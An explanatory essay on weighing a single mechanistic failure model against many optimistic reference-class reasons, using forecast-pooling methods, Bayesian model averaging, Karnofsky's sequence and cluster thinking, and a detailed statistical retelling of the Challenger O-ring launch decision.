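# How to weigh one detailed model of failure against many general reasons to expect success

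## The problem, and what averaging does to it

People judging whether a project will fail often have two kinds of conflicting evidence. One is a specific, step-by-step account of how the project would go wrong. The other is a set of general reasons to expect success, such as a good record, similar projects that went well, or experienced staff's feeling that this one is sound. Engineers faced this conflict before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, as did analysts of American mortgage securities before 2008. It also arises in the current dispute over whether advanced AI systems will stay under human control. Detailed warnings are sometimes wrong, as when well-known books of the 1960s described how mass famine would sweep the world in the 1970s and those famines did not happen. Anyone who has to act therefore needs a way to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

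Suppose a town has built a footbridge that hangs from steel cables, and it wants to know the chance that the bridge will collapse within twenty years. One engineer has studied the anchorages, the blocks in which the cables end. Meltwater carrying road salt runs down the cable, collects inside the anchorage where inspectors cannot see it, and corrodes the steel strands. After enough winters, the remaining steel cannot hold up a crowd. The engineer puts the chance of collapse at 60%. This is a *mechanistic failure model*, a description of the causal steps by which a system would fail that lets other people check each step.

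But there are also five reasons to expect the bridge to hold. The contractor has built many bridges, and few have collapsed. Cable footbridges rarely collapse. A bridge of similar design in the next valley is in good condition. The town's senior engineer has a good feeling about this bridge. An insurer has offered a premium that implies a low risk. Each of these is an *optimistic framing*, a general reason to expect success that does not trace the causal steps. Suppose each implies a 2% risk.

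Most of these framings depend on a *reference class*, the set of past cases that someone judges similar enough for their success rate to serve as a forecast. If one in fifty cable footbridges collapsed within twenty years, that class gives a 2% chance of collapse over the same period. Choosing the class takes judgement, though. The class of cable footbridges is fairly large, but only a tiny number have closed anchorages beside salted roads, and those may collapse at a very different rate. *The Outside View isn’t magic*, a 2017 essay on this style of forecasting, calls it "reference class tennis" when one side insists that an example belongs in the class and the other side denies it.

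### Two ways to average

With six numbers on the table, the natural move is to average them. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, introduce the task through a meteorologist who owes the governor of Florida a single probability that a hurricane will hit Miami. Three weather models give 10%, 25% and 70%, and the meteorologist trusts them equally. Researchers have mostly studied two methods for such cases. The *linear pool* is a weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities:

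$$p = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

Here each $w_i$ is a *model weight*, the share of belief that goes to one model, and the weights add up to 1. The *logarithmic pool* averages on a different scale. It turns each probability into odds, takes the logarithm, averages the results, and converts the average back into a probability:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The choice hardly matters for the governor, where equal weights give 35% with the linear pool and 31% with the logarithmic pool. It matters much more for the bridge, where these two respectable methods differ almost threefold with the same inputs and equal weights. The linear pool gives (60 + 5 × 2) / 6, or 11.7%. The logarithmic pool averages log-odds. A probability of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, whose logarithm is 0.405, and 2% means odds of 1 to 49, whose logarithm is −3.892. The average of 0.405 and five copies of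 −3.892 is −3.176, which converts back to 4.0%.

The gap arises because log-odds stretch the differences between probabilities near zero. The probabilities 2% and 0.01% are close, but their log-odds are further apart than those of 60% and 2%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives a simple example that pools 0.1% with 50% at equal weights. The logarithmic pool gives about 3%, while a linear average gives 25%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says that the logarithmic pool "takes experts seriously when they assign low probabilities".

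The linear pool cannot fall below the failure model's weight times its probability, because no term in the sum can be negative. For the bridge, that minimum is one sixth of 60%, or 10%, however low the other five framings put the risk. If all five drop from 2% to 0.01%, the linear pool falls only from 11.7% to 10.0%, while the logarithmic pool falls from 4.0% to 0.05%. If just one of the five drops from 2% to one in a million, the linear pool falls only to 11.3%, but the logarithmic pool falls to 0.8%. If that framing goes to zero and no other framing puts collapse at 100%, the logarithmic pool goes to zero too.

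*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay that drew a long argument in its comments, argues for keeping the floor. Suppose that one source is roughly right and the others add nothing, but nobody knows which source is the good one. Then the chance of collapse is the sum of each source's probability times the chance that it is the good one, which is the linear pool. The essay adds that an unreliable source can shift an average of log-odds without limit, but can shift an average of probabilities by no more than its own weight.

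One reader replied with the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten, so the linear pool is near one in a hundred, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. Another reader used the same numbers for the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people guess one in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth looks the sequence up in a database, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and answers one in ten. Here the tenth person's estimate is the one to believe. Because the ten numbers are the same in both examples, we can't tell from the numbers alone which one the engineer with the corrosion model resembles.

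Mathematics alone does not settle which pool to use, because each has a property that the other lacks. If all the sources update on the same piece of evidence in the same way, a logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether the updating or the pooling comes first. Neyman and Roughgarden note that a linear pool does not. However, linear averages of the probabilities of several exclusive outcomes still add up to 100%, while averages of log-odds may not. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which three experts each give 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log-odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling fixes this, and the problem does not arise for a yes-or-no question such as whether a bridge collapses.

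### How many views are there?

The figures of 11.7% and 4.0% both come from counting the five framings as five separate views, which is doubtful. The insurer probably set the premium from the record of cable footbridges. The senior engineer's good feeling comes from years spent with those same bridges, which include the contractor's. If the five framings are really one view in five forms, that view and the failure model should get equal weight. The linear pool then gives 31% and the logarithmic pool 14.9%.

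| Framings at 2%, beside one failure model at 60% | Equal linear weights | Equal log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 11.7% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 31% | 14.9% |

The bridge is the same in every row. Only the count of framings changes, and in some rows this moves the answer more than the choice of pool does. A town official who wants a lower figure can get one by thinking of more ways to express the same confidence. Someone who wants a higher figure can split the corrosion model into one version for water that enters from above and one for water that enters from the side. If each gives 60%, the linear pool with five framings rises to 18.6%.

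The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt raised this problem in 2014, in the comments on *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, an essay for the charity evaluator GiveWell by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. If you average two models, A and B, and then add a slight variation on A, the result may change considerably even though you have learned almost nothing new. Cotton-Barratt suggested dividing the credence in A between A and its variant or, better, keeping track of how independent the models are. Karnofsky agreed, and conceded that his simplified formula assumed independence and so exaggerated how much each extra model adds.

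Most real sources fall between full independence and mere repetition. They have *correlated errors*, meaning they tend to be wrong together, because they share data, assumptions or incentives. Statisticians can use the strength of the correlation to calculate an *effective number of models*. This calculation mattered greatly for mortgage forecasts before 2008.

When sources have independent evidence, the right answer can also lie outside the range of their estimates, whereas an average always stays within it. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example. Two experts start from 50%, collect separate evidence, and each comes down to 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the proposition, so together they have 9 to 1, and the right answer is 10%. If both had started from 10% and gone *up* to 25%, the same reasoning would give 50%. Somebody who knows only that two experts said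 25% cannot tell whether to answer 10% or 50%. A full Bayesian treatment would track all the dependence between sources, but Neyman and Roughgarden observe that this makes it hard to apply and, in full generality, computationally intractable.

### Weights from past predictions

Equal weights make sense when nobody knows which view is better. Often somebody knows a little. *Bayesian model averaging* is a linear pool in which each model's weight is the probability, in the light of the data so far, that the model is the correct one. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the standard formula:

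$$P(M_k \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid M_k)\,P(M_k)}{\sum_j P(\text{data} \mid M_j)\,P(M_j)}$$

A model starts with a prior credence, $P(M_k)$, and gains weight in proportion to the probability it assigned to what then happened. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes the weight as the probability that a forecast is the best one, given its performance over a training period.

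Suppose the town starts by giving equal weight to the corrosion model and a single optimistic view. An inspector then finds rust stains below an anchorage. Such stains had a 30% probability under the corrosion model and 10% under the optimistic view, so the weights become 75% and 25%. If the two forecasts of collapse don't change, the pooled risk rises from 31% to 45.5%. (The seal damage that engineers found before the Challenger launch was evidence of this sort.) Evidence that both views predicted equally well doesn't change the weights. For example, twenty safe years for bridges beside unsalted roads would leave them the same, because the engineer also expected those bridges to stand.

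The formula suits cases where one of the listed models is true, a limitation Yao and colleagues discuss at length. If none is true, the formula still moves all the weight onto the least wrong model as data accumulate, even where a mixture would predict better. The weights can also change greatly with choices that look harmless. For example, if the data place a parameter between −1 and 1, widening the model's prior for that parameter from a range of 10 to a range of 100 or 1,000 hardly changes the model's predictions, but it divides the model's probability by roughly 10 or 100.

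Their alternative is stacking, which sets each data point aside in turn, predicts it from the rest, and picks the weights that would have given the best combined predictions. *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (2026), a paper on the probability of joint extreme events, uses stacking alongside the Bayesian weights because, with enough data, stacking finds the best available mixture even when the true model is not on the list.

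Learned weights seem to matter more than the choice between linear and log-odds averaging, at least where there is plenty of data to learn from. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and tested whether two weaker forecasters could together match the strongest in their group. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. With equal weights, the two methods did about equally well. Linear averages matched or beat the strongest forecaster for 6.2% of the 1,121 pairs, and log-odds averages did so for 4.6%. When the weights were fitted to a random half of the questions and tested on the other half, the linear figure rose to 28.1% and the log-odds figure to 7.5%. Larger teams of three, four or five brought no steady improvement.

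The fitted weights did not have to add up to 1, so the method could also correct forecasters whose probabilities were too high or too low. A control experiment indicated that this correction alone does not generally explain the gain.

The harder problem is that the town has no large set of known answers for bridges like its own, whereas each of those groups shared more than a thousand questions with known answers. In the discussion at GiveWell, Cotton-Barratt said that people usually have data for the parts of a causal model but not for the whole, because nobody has yet been able to measure what they want to predict. An engineer can test how fast salt water corrodes steel and how much water gets into an anchorage, but can't look up a collapse rate for this bridge.

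### Framings that contradict the mechanism, and framings that are silent about it

All the averages so far assume that the six numbers are rival answers to one question. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, pointed out in a comment on Karnofsky's essay that this is often untrue. Models may exclude one another, or they may be complementary ways of looking at the same thing, and the two cases require different mathematics. For optimistic framings, the distinction is one of *scope*, meaning whether a body of evidence bears on the failure mechanism in question under the relevant conditions.

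A framing *contradicts* the mechanism when it gives a reason to think that one of the steps does not happen. If the bridge in the next valley has the same anchorages, is exposed to just as much road salt, and has stood for twenty years, its survival counts against the corrosion model. A framing is *silent* when its evidence would look the same whether or not the mechanism exists. The contractor's record is silent if the other bridges are all in places where nobody salts the roads. It still measures the risk from everything except salt, including welds, foundations, floods and overloading.

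If the framings are silent, averaging them against the failure model is a mistake, because causes of failure add. Let the town have a 50% credence that the mechanism is present, meaning that salt water really does get into the anchorages. If it is present, it causes collapse with a probability of 60%. Independent other causes bring the bridge down with a probability of 2%. The bridge survives only if it escapes both:

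$$P(\text{collapse}) = 1 - (1 - 0.5 \times 0.6)(1 - 0.02) = 31.4\%$$

That is close to the 31% from the linear pool with two views because both calculations put half the belief in a world with dangerous corrosion and half in a world without it. They differ slightly because ordinary causes threaten the bridge in both worlds. But here the risk stays at 31.4% whether there are five or fifty framings that don't address corrosion, because those framings can only refine the 2% estimate of the risk from ordinary causes.

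A framing that contradicts the mechanism instead changes the risk by changing the 50% credence in the mechanism. Suppose that both bridges share the mechanism or neither does, and that the bridge in the next valley faced the same risks over its own twenty years. It had a 39% chance of surviving with the mechanism and a 98% chance without it. Its survival therefore cuts the credence in the mechanism from 50% to about 29%, and the risk to the town's bridge falls to about 19%. This is a real reduction that the town can explain, unlike one that comes from counting a vote for optimism in a pool of six.

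Reactor engineers do this kind of adding on a large scale with diagrams called fault trees. The approach requires someone to supply the 50% and to be right that the other causes are independent of the salt.

*The Outside View isn't magic* goes further and holds that a good enough causal model makes reference classes unnecessary. Its example is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As long as people know this only as a pattern, they can argue over which cases belong to it. Once they understand why it happens (schools find ways to raise test scores without teaching better), they can tell when it won't happen and no longer need to argue over classes. The essay makes an exception for reference classes that reveal human bias, such as the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. The claim seems right for models with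 enough variables and enough data behind them, but a warning about a new bridge usually has neither. If a town had heard twenty detailed warnings from the same engineer, all of them wrong, it would have good reason to lower its credence in the twenty-first.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky's essay treats the same conflict as a problem of how to make decisions. In what he calls *sequence thinking*, a person relies on one model of the world, breaks the decision into questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever conclusion the guesses imply. In *cluster thinking*, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes which choice each one implies, and weighs those choices against each other. The two methods handle uncertainty differently. A sequence thinker may discount a shaky estimate by 90% or 95%, but a large enough estimate still determines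 the decision. A cluster thinker limits the influence of a shaky perspective, however large the numbers it produces. Karnofsky calls this "sandboxing". The limit depends on robustness, which he describes as the odds that a view would stay the same with more information, more perspectives or more intelligence.

His case for the limit begins with how easily one wrong estimate can ruin a long chain of probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson had argued for signing up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, from ten propositions, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. If even one of those probabilities should have been one in 100,000, or if Hanson had overlooked a condition that unlikely, the calculation is useless. Failure models have the same weakness. Five steps at 90% each multiply to 59%, about the engineer's figure for the bridge. If one step should be only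 10%, perhaps because the anchorage has a drain that the engineer missed, the product is 6.6%.

Karnofsky also asks the reader to imagine being drunk and thinking of an argument for jumping from a height. Any attempt to adjust for the drunkenness would rely on the same impaired mind, so a fixed limit on how much strange arguments can influence decisions is safer. He adds that expert opinion often predicts which way unconsidered arguments will point. His empirical evidence is about forecasting. He writes that successful prediction systems in finance, software and politics combine several models and avoid giving too much weight to any one that contradicts the rest. He cites the forecaster Nate Silver on the accuracy of group forecasts, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock's distinction between "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who have one big one.

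He still values detailed models. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking because it exposes assumptions to criticism and lets people make predictions in unfamiliar settings, where patterns from familiar ones no longer hold. In some scientific and engineering applications, he says, the chain of reasoning is so much more robust than the alternatives that people can rely on it alone. A corrosion model based on measured salt levels and tested steel might qualify, but one sketched in an afternoon would not.

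Critics in the comments worried about limiting an argument's weight when the stakes are high. Beckstead imagined a choice with several arguments about rudeness, oddity and company policy, and one about a conceivable route to a nuclear meltdown. He wanted a procedure that would make the meltdown argument decisive. Karnofsky answered that he would tightly limit only extremely uncertain arguments; a moderately certain one could still matter a lot if it concerned something very important. Robert Wiblin, another commenter, conjectured that cluster thinking goes wrong less often, but in the cases that matter most. Karnofsky disagreed, saying he had meant his examples to show that sequence thinking leads to choices that seem clearly irrational, not just ones that turn out wrong most of the time.

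A later objection concerns the forecasting evidence. In a 2026 discussion under *The best cause will disappoint you*, an essay on why the top-ranked option tends to fall short of its estimate, a reader cited Karnofsky's observation about successful prediction systems. The reply was that those systems average *predictions*, which people judge by measures such as the Brier score, while cluster thinking averages *decisions*. Success at averaging predictions is not evidence for averaging decisions. Someone who averages predictions and then picks the action with the best expected value gets no sandboxing, because a model with extreme claims can still dominate the calculation.

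Voting on recommendations and averaging probabilities can lead to opposite decisions about the bridge. Suppose a collapse would cost $100 million and a rebuild that removes the risk would cost $3 million. At a 2% chance of collapse, the expected loss is $2 million, so each of the five framings supports leaving the bridge alone. At 60%, the expected loss is $60 million, so the failure model supports rebuilding. An equal vote on the recommendations goes five to one against rebuilding. Averaging the probabilities first supports rebuilding, since the expected loss is $11.7 million with the linear pool and $4 million with the logarithmic one. Karnofsky's method is subtler than an equal vote, and he could give the engineer more than one vote if the corrosion model were robust. But the argument for giving the engineer only a small share has to rest on the fragility of the model's steps. It can't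 rest on the good record of averaged forecasts, because averaging the forecasts for this bridge leads to rebuilding it.

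## The Challenger launch: a record of success against a fault in a seal

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, had explained how cold weather could let hot gas escape from a booster, and had advised against launching. The evidence against their warning was a record of 24 shuttle flights without a loss. Enough of the evidence survives to estimate how strong each side's case was that evening.

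### How the seal failed

Each booster was a stack of steel cases. Workers at the launch site fitted the lower rim of one case into a U-shaped slot in the rim of the case below to form a field joint. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to keep the burning gas in. The primary ring sealed the joint, and the secondary ring was a backup. Putty shielded both from the heat.

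In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the failure step by step. At ignition, gas pressure pushes the walls of the cases outward, which bends the joint and widens the gap that the rings have to close, by as much as 0.029 of an inch at the primary ring. The gap is fully open about 0.6 seconds after ignition. Thiokol's designers had expected pressure to close the gap, but a 1977 test with pressurised water showed that pressure opened it. Engineers named the effect *joint rotation*.

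The ring therefore has to move quickly. Gas should press on one side and force it into the gap, ideally within the first 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. This works well only if there is some space between the ring and the wall of its groove, so that the gas has a surface to push against. A warm ring springs back towards its round shape as the joint opens, which frees that space and helps the ring follow the metal, but a cold ring stays squashed. The Commission found that a ring at 75°F was five times more responsive than one at 30°F. Thiokol had seen the same tendency in its bench tests in 1985. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the moving metal, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers stopped.

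If the ring seats too late, hot gas blows past it and erodes the rubber before the ring has sealed. The backup ring may not help, because joint rotation opens its gap too. On Challenger, the coldest part of the joint that failed was at about 28°F. Cameras recorded smoke from that joint 0.678 seconds after ignition, and a flame at about 58 seconds. The flame reached the external fuel tank, and the vehicle broke apart.

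Cold did not make this outcome certain. In small-scale tests at 25°F, a joint with an initial gap of 0.004 inches, the likely average in the failed joint, did not seal, while joints with a gap of 0.010 inches sealed with slight leakage. Putty could delay the gas, ice could unseat the backup ring, and repeated use had stretched the cases. The Commission blamed a design that was too sensitive to all of these factors, including temperature.

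### The teleconference

On 27 January, the forecast temperature for the next morning's launch was 26°F. Thiokol's engineers arranged a teleconference with NASA staff at the launch site and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. The Presidential Commission later took testimony from most of the main participants.

The engineers could show that cold rubber regained its shape slowly. They could also show that on the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985 with the joints at 53°F, hot gas had got past the primary rings of two field joints. The gas had left soot in the grease along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees, which the engineer Roger Boisjoly described as black like coal. But they couldn't give a probability of failure. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get more data on the rubber since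 October. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past the seals on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left much more soot.

The engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. That was the lowest temperature in their experience, and they did not claim that seals began to fail there, so the limit was easy to attack. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, objected that they were inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old rules, and that the rule might delay the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation, although he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. NASA also had some physical evidence in its favor from two tests at 30°F in which an O-ring had sealed, though the test rig was a full-size groove and not a real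 joint.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. The managers then returned to the call, said that temperature was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. Robert Lund, the vice president who had presented the original advice, later testified, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

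No one could have proved that the joints would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out at the hearing that five of the joints did not fail, so any proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. Requiring proof would have meant rejecting the engineers' warning even though it was correct, and the same problem recurs in safety arguments generally. The data were inconclusive in the sense that they left room for doubt, but inconclusive data can still change the odds a great deal, and nobody on the call calculated by how much.

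### "A safety factor of three"

The case for flying rested mainly on earlier flights. Several had come back with eroded O-rings and none had been lost, so officials concluded that some erosion was tolerable. On the January 1985 flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, technicians had to cut a full radius deep before the ring failed, and officials called this margin "a safety factor of three".

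Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, objected that this reversed the meaning of the term. If engineers design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, the extra strength allows for unexpected loads and flaws in the material. If a beam then cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others, so nothing ruled out erosion three times as deep on the next flight. He compared the argument from earlier flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the second.

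The officials who expected success also had a detailed mathematical model of the erosion. It began with reasonable physics for the heat that a jet of gas delivers to the ring, but its crucial step was a fitted curve rather than a causal account. The model assumed that the depth of erosion rose with the 0.58 power of that heat, because this exponent best fit data on a similar material. Some data points were twice the fitted value and others were half of it, so Feynman thought this scatter alone made erosion of twice the predicted depth unsurprising.

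The erosion model had also already failed a test. The Presidential Commission recorded that the greatest possible erosion under the model was 0.090 inch, and that rings in the laboratory had sealed with 0.095 inch missing. In April 1985, a ring in a different type of joint, at the booster's nozzle, lost 0.171 inch. Mulloy explained that the 0.090 limit applied only if the primary ring sealed, and this ring never did. NASA attributed the failure to a leak test done at too low a pressure, raised the test pressure, and continued launching shuttles.

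His explanation shows why the safety margin did not cover the risk that worried the engineers. The margin described how much damage a ring could survive once it had sealed, but they feared that a cold ring would not seal in time. A later test, in which a ring sealed with 0.125 of an inch cut out of it, raised the margin but still did not address that risk.

### The record of solid rockets

NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Feynman remarked that at management's rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. For failure of the main engines alone, management again estimated 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100.

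The obvious reference class, earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, was alarming and did not support management's confidence. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had studied all of these flights and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900, or about 1 in 25. Some of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for mature rockets. With special care in choosing and inspecting parts, he thought a figure below 1 in 100 might be possible, but 1 in 1,000 probably was not. A shuttle had two boosters, which doubles these risks, so even with special care, a reasonable estimate of the risk from the boosters alone was about 1 in 50 per flight.

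NASA officials replied that Ullian's rockets carried no crew, and that for a vehicle with people aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noticed that the officials rejected historical failure rates in favour of engineering judgment, then cited the history of crewed flight to support their own figure. The engineers themselves thought failure far more likely than management did.

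The joints of the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with an excellent record, were a better optimistic reference class. Thiokol had based its own joint on them. George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, wrote to Mulloy in 1984 that more than a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure, but he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. In the Titan, the insulation of neighbouring cases pressed tightly together, so the gas pressure never reached some of the O-rings. The shuttle's rings took the full pressure with only putty in front of them. The Titan record was good evidence about a joint that depended less on its O-rings than the shuttle's did.

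### What 24 safe flights were worth

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. To compare management's figure with the engineers', take the chance of 24 safe flights under each:

$$\frac{(1-0.00001)^{24}}{(1-0.01)^{24}} = \frac{0.9998}{0.7857} \approx 1.27$$

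So the whole flight record favoured management's figure by only 1.27 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would have ended up giving management's a 56% probability and the engineers' 44%. Their estimate of the risk would have fallen from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 230. The results for other hypotheses are as follows.

| Risk of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Odds in favour of 1 in 100,000 |
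|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 97.6% | 1.02 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 78.6% | 1.27 to 1 |
| 1 in 25 | 37.5% | 2.7 to 1 |

The record of 24 flights without a loss was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe, because even a shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster per flight would usually survive that many. It would take about 230 flights without a loss to favour a risk of 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 100 by 10 to 1, whereas a single loss favours the higher risk by 1,000 to 1.

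Small samples of success can mislead formal calculations in the same way. Paté-Cornell's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, a chapter of the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), describes a study of the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat on re-entry. In 1990 she and a student put the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. Part of their evidence was that maintenance crews had found some tiles very poorly glued. NASA thought the figure too high because flights had gone by without a lost tile. A contractor redid the analysis using the number of tiles lost in flight, which was one in 68 flights, and estimated the risk at 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, the estimate returned to about 1 in 1,000. Paté-Cornell argues that the contractor chose the wrong warning sign, because lost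 tiles were too rare to support an estimate and poorly glued tiles showed a weakness before any fell off.

Feynman made a similar point about the shuttle as a whole. If the risk is substantial, a modest number of flights should produce near failures, and analysts can learn from those without waiting for a disaster. The eroded O-rings were near failures.

### What the damaged rings were worth

The Commission's records list the joint temperature and any damage for each earlier flight. One flight's boosters sank at sea, leaving 23 flights to compare. Seven of these had heat damage or leakage in at least one field joint, including all four flights at 63°F or below but only three of the nineteen at 66°F or above.

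On the night of the teleconference, the managers compared only the flights with damage, which were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. Cherry's *Challenger*, a statistics handout from the University of Waterloo, reprints a plot of those flights beside one that includes the undamaged flights. In the first plot, the points form a rough U, with the most damage at the coldest and warmest temperatures. In the second, the undamaged flights appear as a long row of zeros on the warm side, with none on the cold side. The managers had left these flights out because they thought that flights without damage carried no information about the effect of temperature.

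A likelihood ratio puts a number on the difference. Suppose first that temperature is irrelevant, and each flight has the same chance of damage. The best-fitting rate is 7 in 23, or 30%. Alternatively, suppose that the chance depends on temperature $t$ along an S-shaped curve, the standard *logistic regression*:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

The curve fitted to the Commission's figures gives about a 93% chance of damage at 53°F, 23% at 70°F and 3% at 80°F. Multiplying the probabilities of the outcomes of all 23 flights gives about 0.7 in a million for the constant rate and 34 in a million for the curve, a ratio of roughly 50 to 1 in favour of a temperature effect.

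That overstates the case, because the curve has two adjustable numbers and the constant rate has one. A more flexible model can fit accidents in the data, so the curve would fit somewhat better even if temperature had no effect. A common correction, the Bayesian information criterion, divides the ratio by the square root of the number of observations for each extra adjustable number. With 23 observations, that means dividing by 4.8, which leaves roughly 10 to 1. Somebody who started with even odds on a temperature effect would now put its probability at about 91%.

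The same calculation shows how much evidence the managers lost by leaving out the undamaged flights. The seven damaged flights contribute a factor of about 7 to the ratio of 50, and the sixteen undamaged ones contribute most of the rest, a factor of about 6. The calculation also helps to explain why the argument on the call made no progress. Much of it concerned just two flights, at 53°F and 75°F. If we count only whether damage occurred, the 53°F flight favours the temperature curve by about 3 to 1 and the 75°F flight counts against it by slightly more, so the two roughly cancel out. The difference in the amount of soot was real evidence, but Boisjoly had no way to quantify it.

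These two flights also show why a single result can raise or lower support for a model more when the model makes sharp predictions. The constant rate gives every flight a 30% chance of damage, so no single flight can count much for or against it. The curve gives cold flights a much higher chance of damage than warm ones, so it gains support when a cold flight comes back damaged and loses support when a warm one does. (Each detail added to a prediction is also one more thing that can be wrong.) But a sharp prediction that comes true favors a model only where the rival model predicted something else. Management's figure of 1 in 100,000 was an extremely sharp prediction of success, and it gained almost no support from 24 successes because the engineers' figure predicted most of them too.

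### Could temperature be a lucky find?

An analyst who tries enough variables will find one that seems to explain the damage. If there had been ten equally plausible candidates, a ratio of 10 to 1 for the best one would be unimpressive. The most serious rival to cold as an explanation was the leak test. Technicians checked each joint by pumping air between the rings, and in early 1984 NASA raised the standard pressure for field joints to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. All four cold flights came after this change.

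In a rough check of the flight records, all four cold flights tested at the higher pressure had damaged field joints, compared with two of the eleven warm ones. The link between cold and damage therefore holds when the test pressure is the same. A fuller analysis by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, also found that temperature clearly affected erosion in the field joints, but it found no statistically significant effect of pressure. The Council called this curious, given the physical reasons to blame the putty.

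Thiokol also had the temperature hypothesis before much of the data came in. In February 1985, after the flight at 53°F, it told NASA that low temperature had made leakage more likely, but called the condition acceptable. Nine more flights followed before Challenger. The only cold one, at 58°F, had a damaged field joint, as did one of the eight warm ones. This is a small test, but nobody could have chosen temperature as the variable to fit its results.

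### From a damaged ring to a lost shuttle

However, seven flights had come home without disaster despite damaged field joints. The decision to launch depended on the chance of a catastrophic leak at the forecast temperature of 31°F. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, used logistic regression on data from the 23 earlier flights to estimate the probability of catastrophic field-joint failure at that temperature as at least 13%. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2%.

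*An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), goes through a similar calculation step by step. At 31°F, the chance that gas erodes a given primary ring is 95%. On earlier flights, gas had got past an eroded primary ring in 7 of 24 cases (29%), and in 2 of those 7 the backup ring had eroded too. Multiplying these probabilities gives about an 8% chance, for each joint, that the backup ring erodes.

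The last link is the chance that an eroded backup ring then fails. No backup ring had failed before Challenger, so the flights gave no direct estimate, and the appendix used engineering evidence instead. Boisjoly had written in July 1985 that if a primary ring in a field joint failed to seal, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. If the chance at this last link is 50% and the six field joints fail independently, the risk to the shuttle is about 21%. If the chance is only 10%, the risk is about 5%. The 13% figure lies between these, and much of the uncertainty comes from this last link.

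The first link is also uncertain. The forecast of 31°F was 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, and a curve that fits well between 53°F and 81°F may be wrong outside that range. The National Research Council gave a 90% interval of 50% to nearly 100% for the chance of erosion in each joint, and warned that its example only illustrated a method. Bench tests showed that the rubber responded more slowly as it cooled, which supported the direction of the curve but could not establish its height at 31°F. NASA's two successful tests at 30°F gave some reason to hope that the height was lower than the curve implied.

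Both analyses were also done in hindsight, when it was known which joint had failed and cold was already suspected. The people on the call had a few hours, handwritten charts and many other parts of the shuttle to worry about. But the flight data and the statistical method both existed in January 1986. The Commission concluded that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link with temperature, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one.

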